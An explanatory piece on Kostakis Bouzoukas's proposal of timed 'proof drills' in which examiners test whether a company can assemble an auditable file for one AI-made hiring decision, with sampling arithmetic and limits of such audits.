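An examiner can test whether a company's records are usable before the standards are ready. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, published in The Regulatory Review in March 2026, proposes choosing one real case and giving the organisation a fixed time to assemble a file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. It suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, adjusted to the risk. The AI Act doesn't require such drills.

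Suppose an examiner chooses an applicant whom the retailer's agents rejected on 3 March without human review. Bouzoukas's file has four parts, which in this case would contain:

1. What happened: the CV, the agent's score, the supervisor's verdict, the rejection email and any changes a person made, each with its time.
2. Which system was running: the versions of the agent and the supervisor, their instructions and main settings, and the approvals for important changes to them.
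3. What the decision relied on: the job requirements and any other information that influenced the score, with its source.
4. Who was responsible: the person in charge of review, the checks that took place, the monitoring results for that period and the reasons for any later changes to the system.

The retailer can protect private information by redacting it or controlling who sees it, as long as the reviewer can still trace the evidence. Bouzoukas would limit the drill to cases where AI changed something consequential, such as the priority of a complaint.

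If the retailer can't produce the file in time, Bouzoukas treats this as a sign of a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. If the supervisor's verdict was never recorded, similar decisions probably have the same gap. If the record exists but took a week to find, the retailer may only need a better search system. Neither failure shows that the applicant deserved an interview, but either one refutes a claim that the retailer can reconstruct any decision within 72 hours.

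A company that rehearses by itself could pick its test case from the 200 decisions its recruiter reviewed, which are likely to have the best records. An examiner would learn more by choosing cases at random from the careers website's list of applications, which the agents and the supervisor don't control, and by including many that the supervisor approved.

Finding a usable record for one decision is weak evidence that the other decisions have them. If one in ten decisions lacked a usable record, a randomly chosen decision would still pass nine times out of ten. The examiner would need to check 29 random decisions, and find that all had usable records, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten are missing them.

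Even 29 complete files wouldn't show that the decisions were right, or how many bad ones the supervisor misses. A file can accurately record an unfair rejection, or it can contain false entries. All 30 applicants wrongly rejected over career breaks could have complete files with plausible reasons. The examiner would have to compare rejection rates across all 20,000 applications to discover what had happened to them.
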